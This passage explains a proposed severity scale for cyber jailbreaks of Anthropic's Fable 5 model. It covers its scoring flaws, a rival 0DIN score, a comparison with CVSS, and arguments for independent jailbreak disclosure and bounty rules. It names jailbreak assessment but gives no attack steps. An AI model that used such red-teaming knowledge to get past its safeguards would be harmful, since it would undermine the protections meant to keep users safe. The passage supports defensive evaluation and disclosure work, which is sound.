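If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. If the capability gain is even slightly above zero, the other three scores also count, and the rating could rise considerably. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was any gain, so the scale alone would not have settled their dispute, but they could have used it to decide which test to run first.

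Adding the scores together can also give odd results. If each criterion had a maximum score of 4, a well-known trick of little use to an attacker could score 1, 1, 4 and 4 in the order listed, for a total of 10. A powerful, versatile attack that takes great skill to find and use could score 4, 4, 1 and 1, which gives the same total. Assessors could raise the rating of the powerful attack, but they couldn't lower the rating of the trick.

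None of Anthropic's criteria directly measures whether an attack transfers to other companies' models. Its scale might give a transferable attack a lower rating, because an attacker who can already get the same help from another company's model gains less from Fable 5. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug bounty company 0DIN, describes a competing score that gives 40% of its weight to how many developers and models an attack affects.

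### Who uses the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's scale is not yet nearly as well established. Anthropic still calls it an early draft, and as of early October 2026 there was no public sign that a later version existed or that another company had formally adopted it.

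In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Gleave of FAR.AI support the scale and want other developers to join the work. They object that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate the severity. They want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company.

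Anthropic now lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. It doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks still requires confidentiality. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, reasoning that the risk in those areas is no smaller than in cyber.
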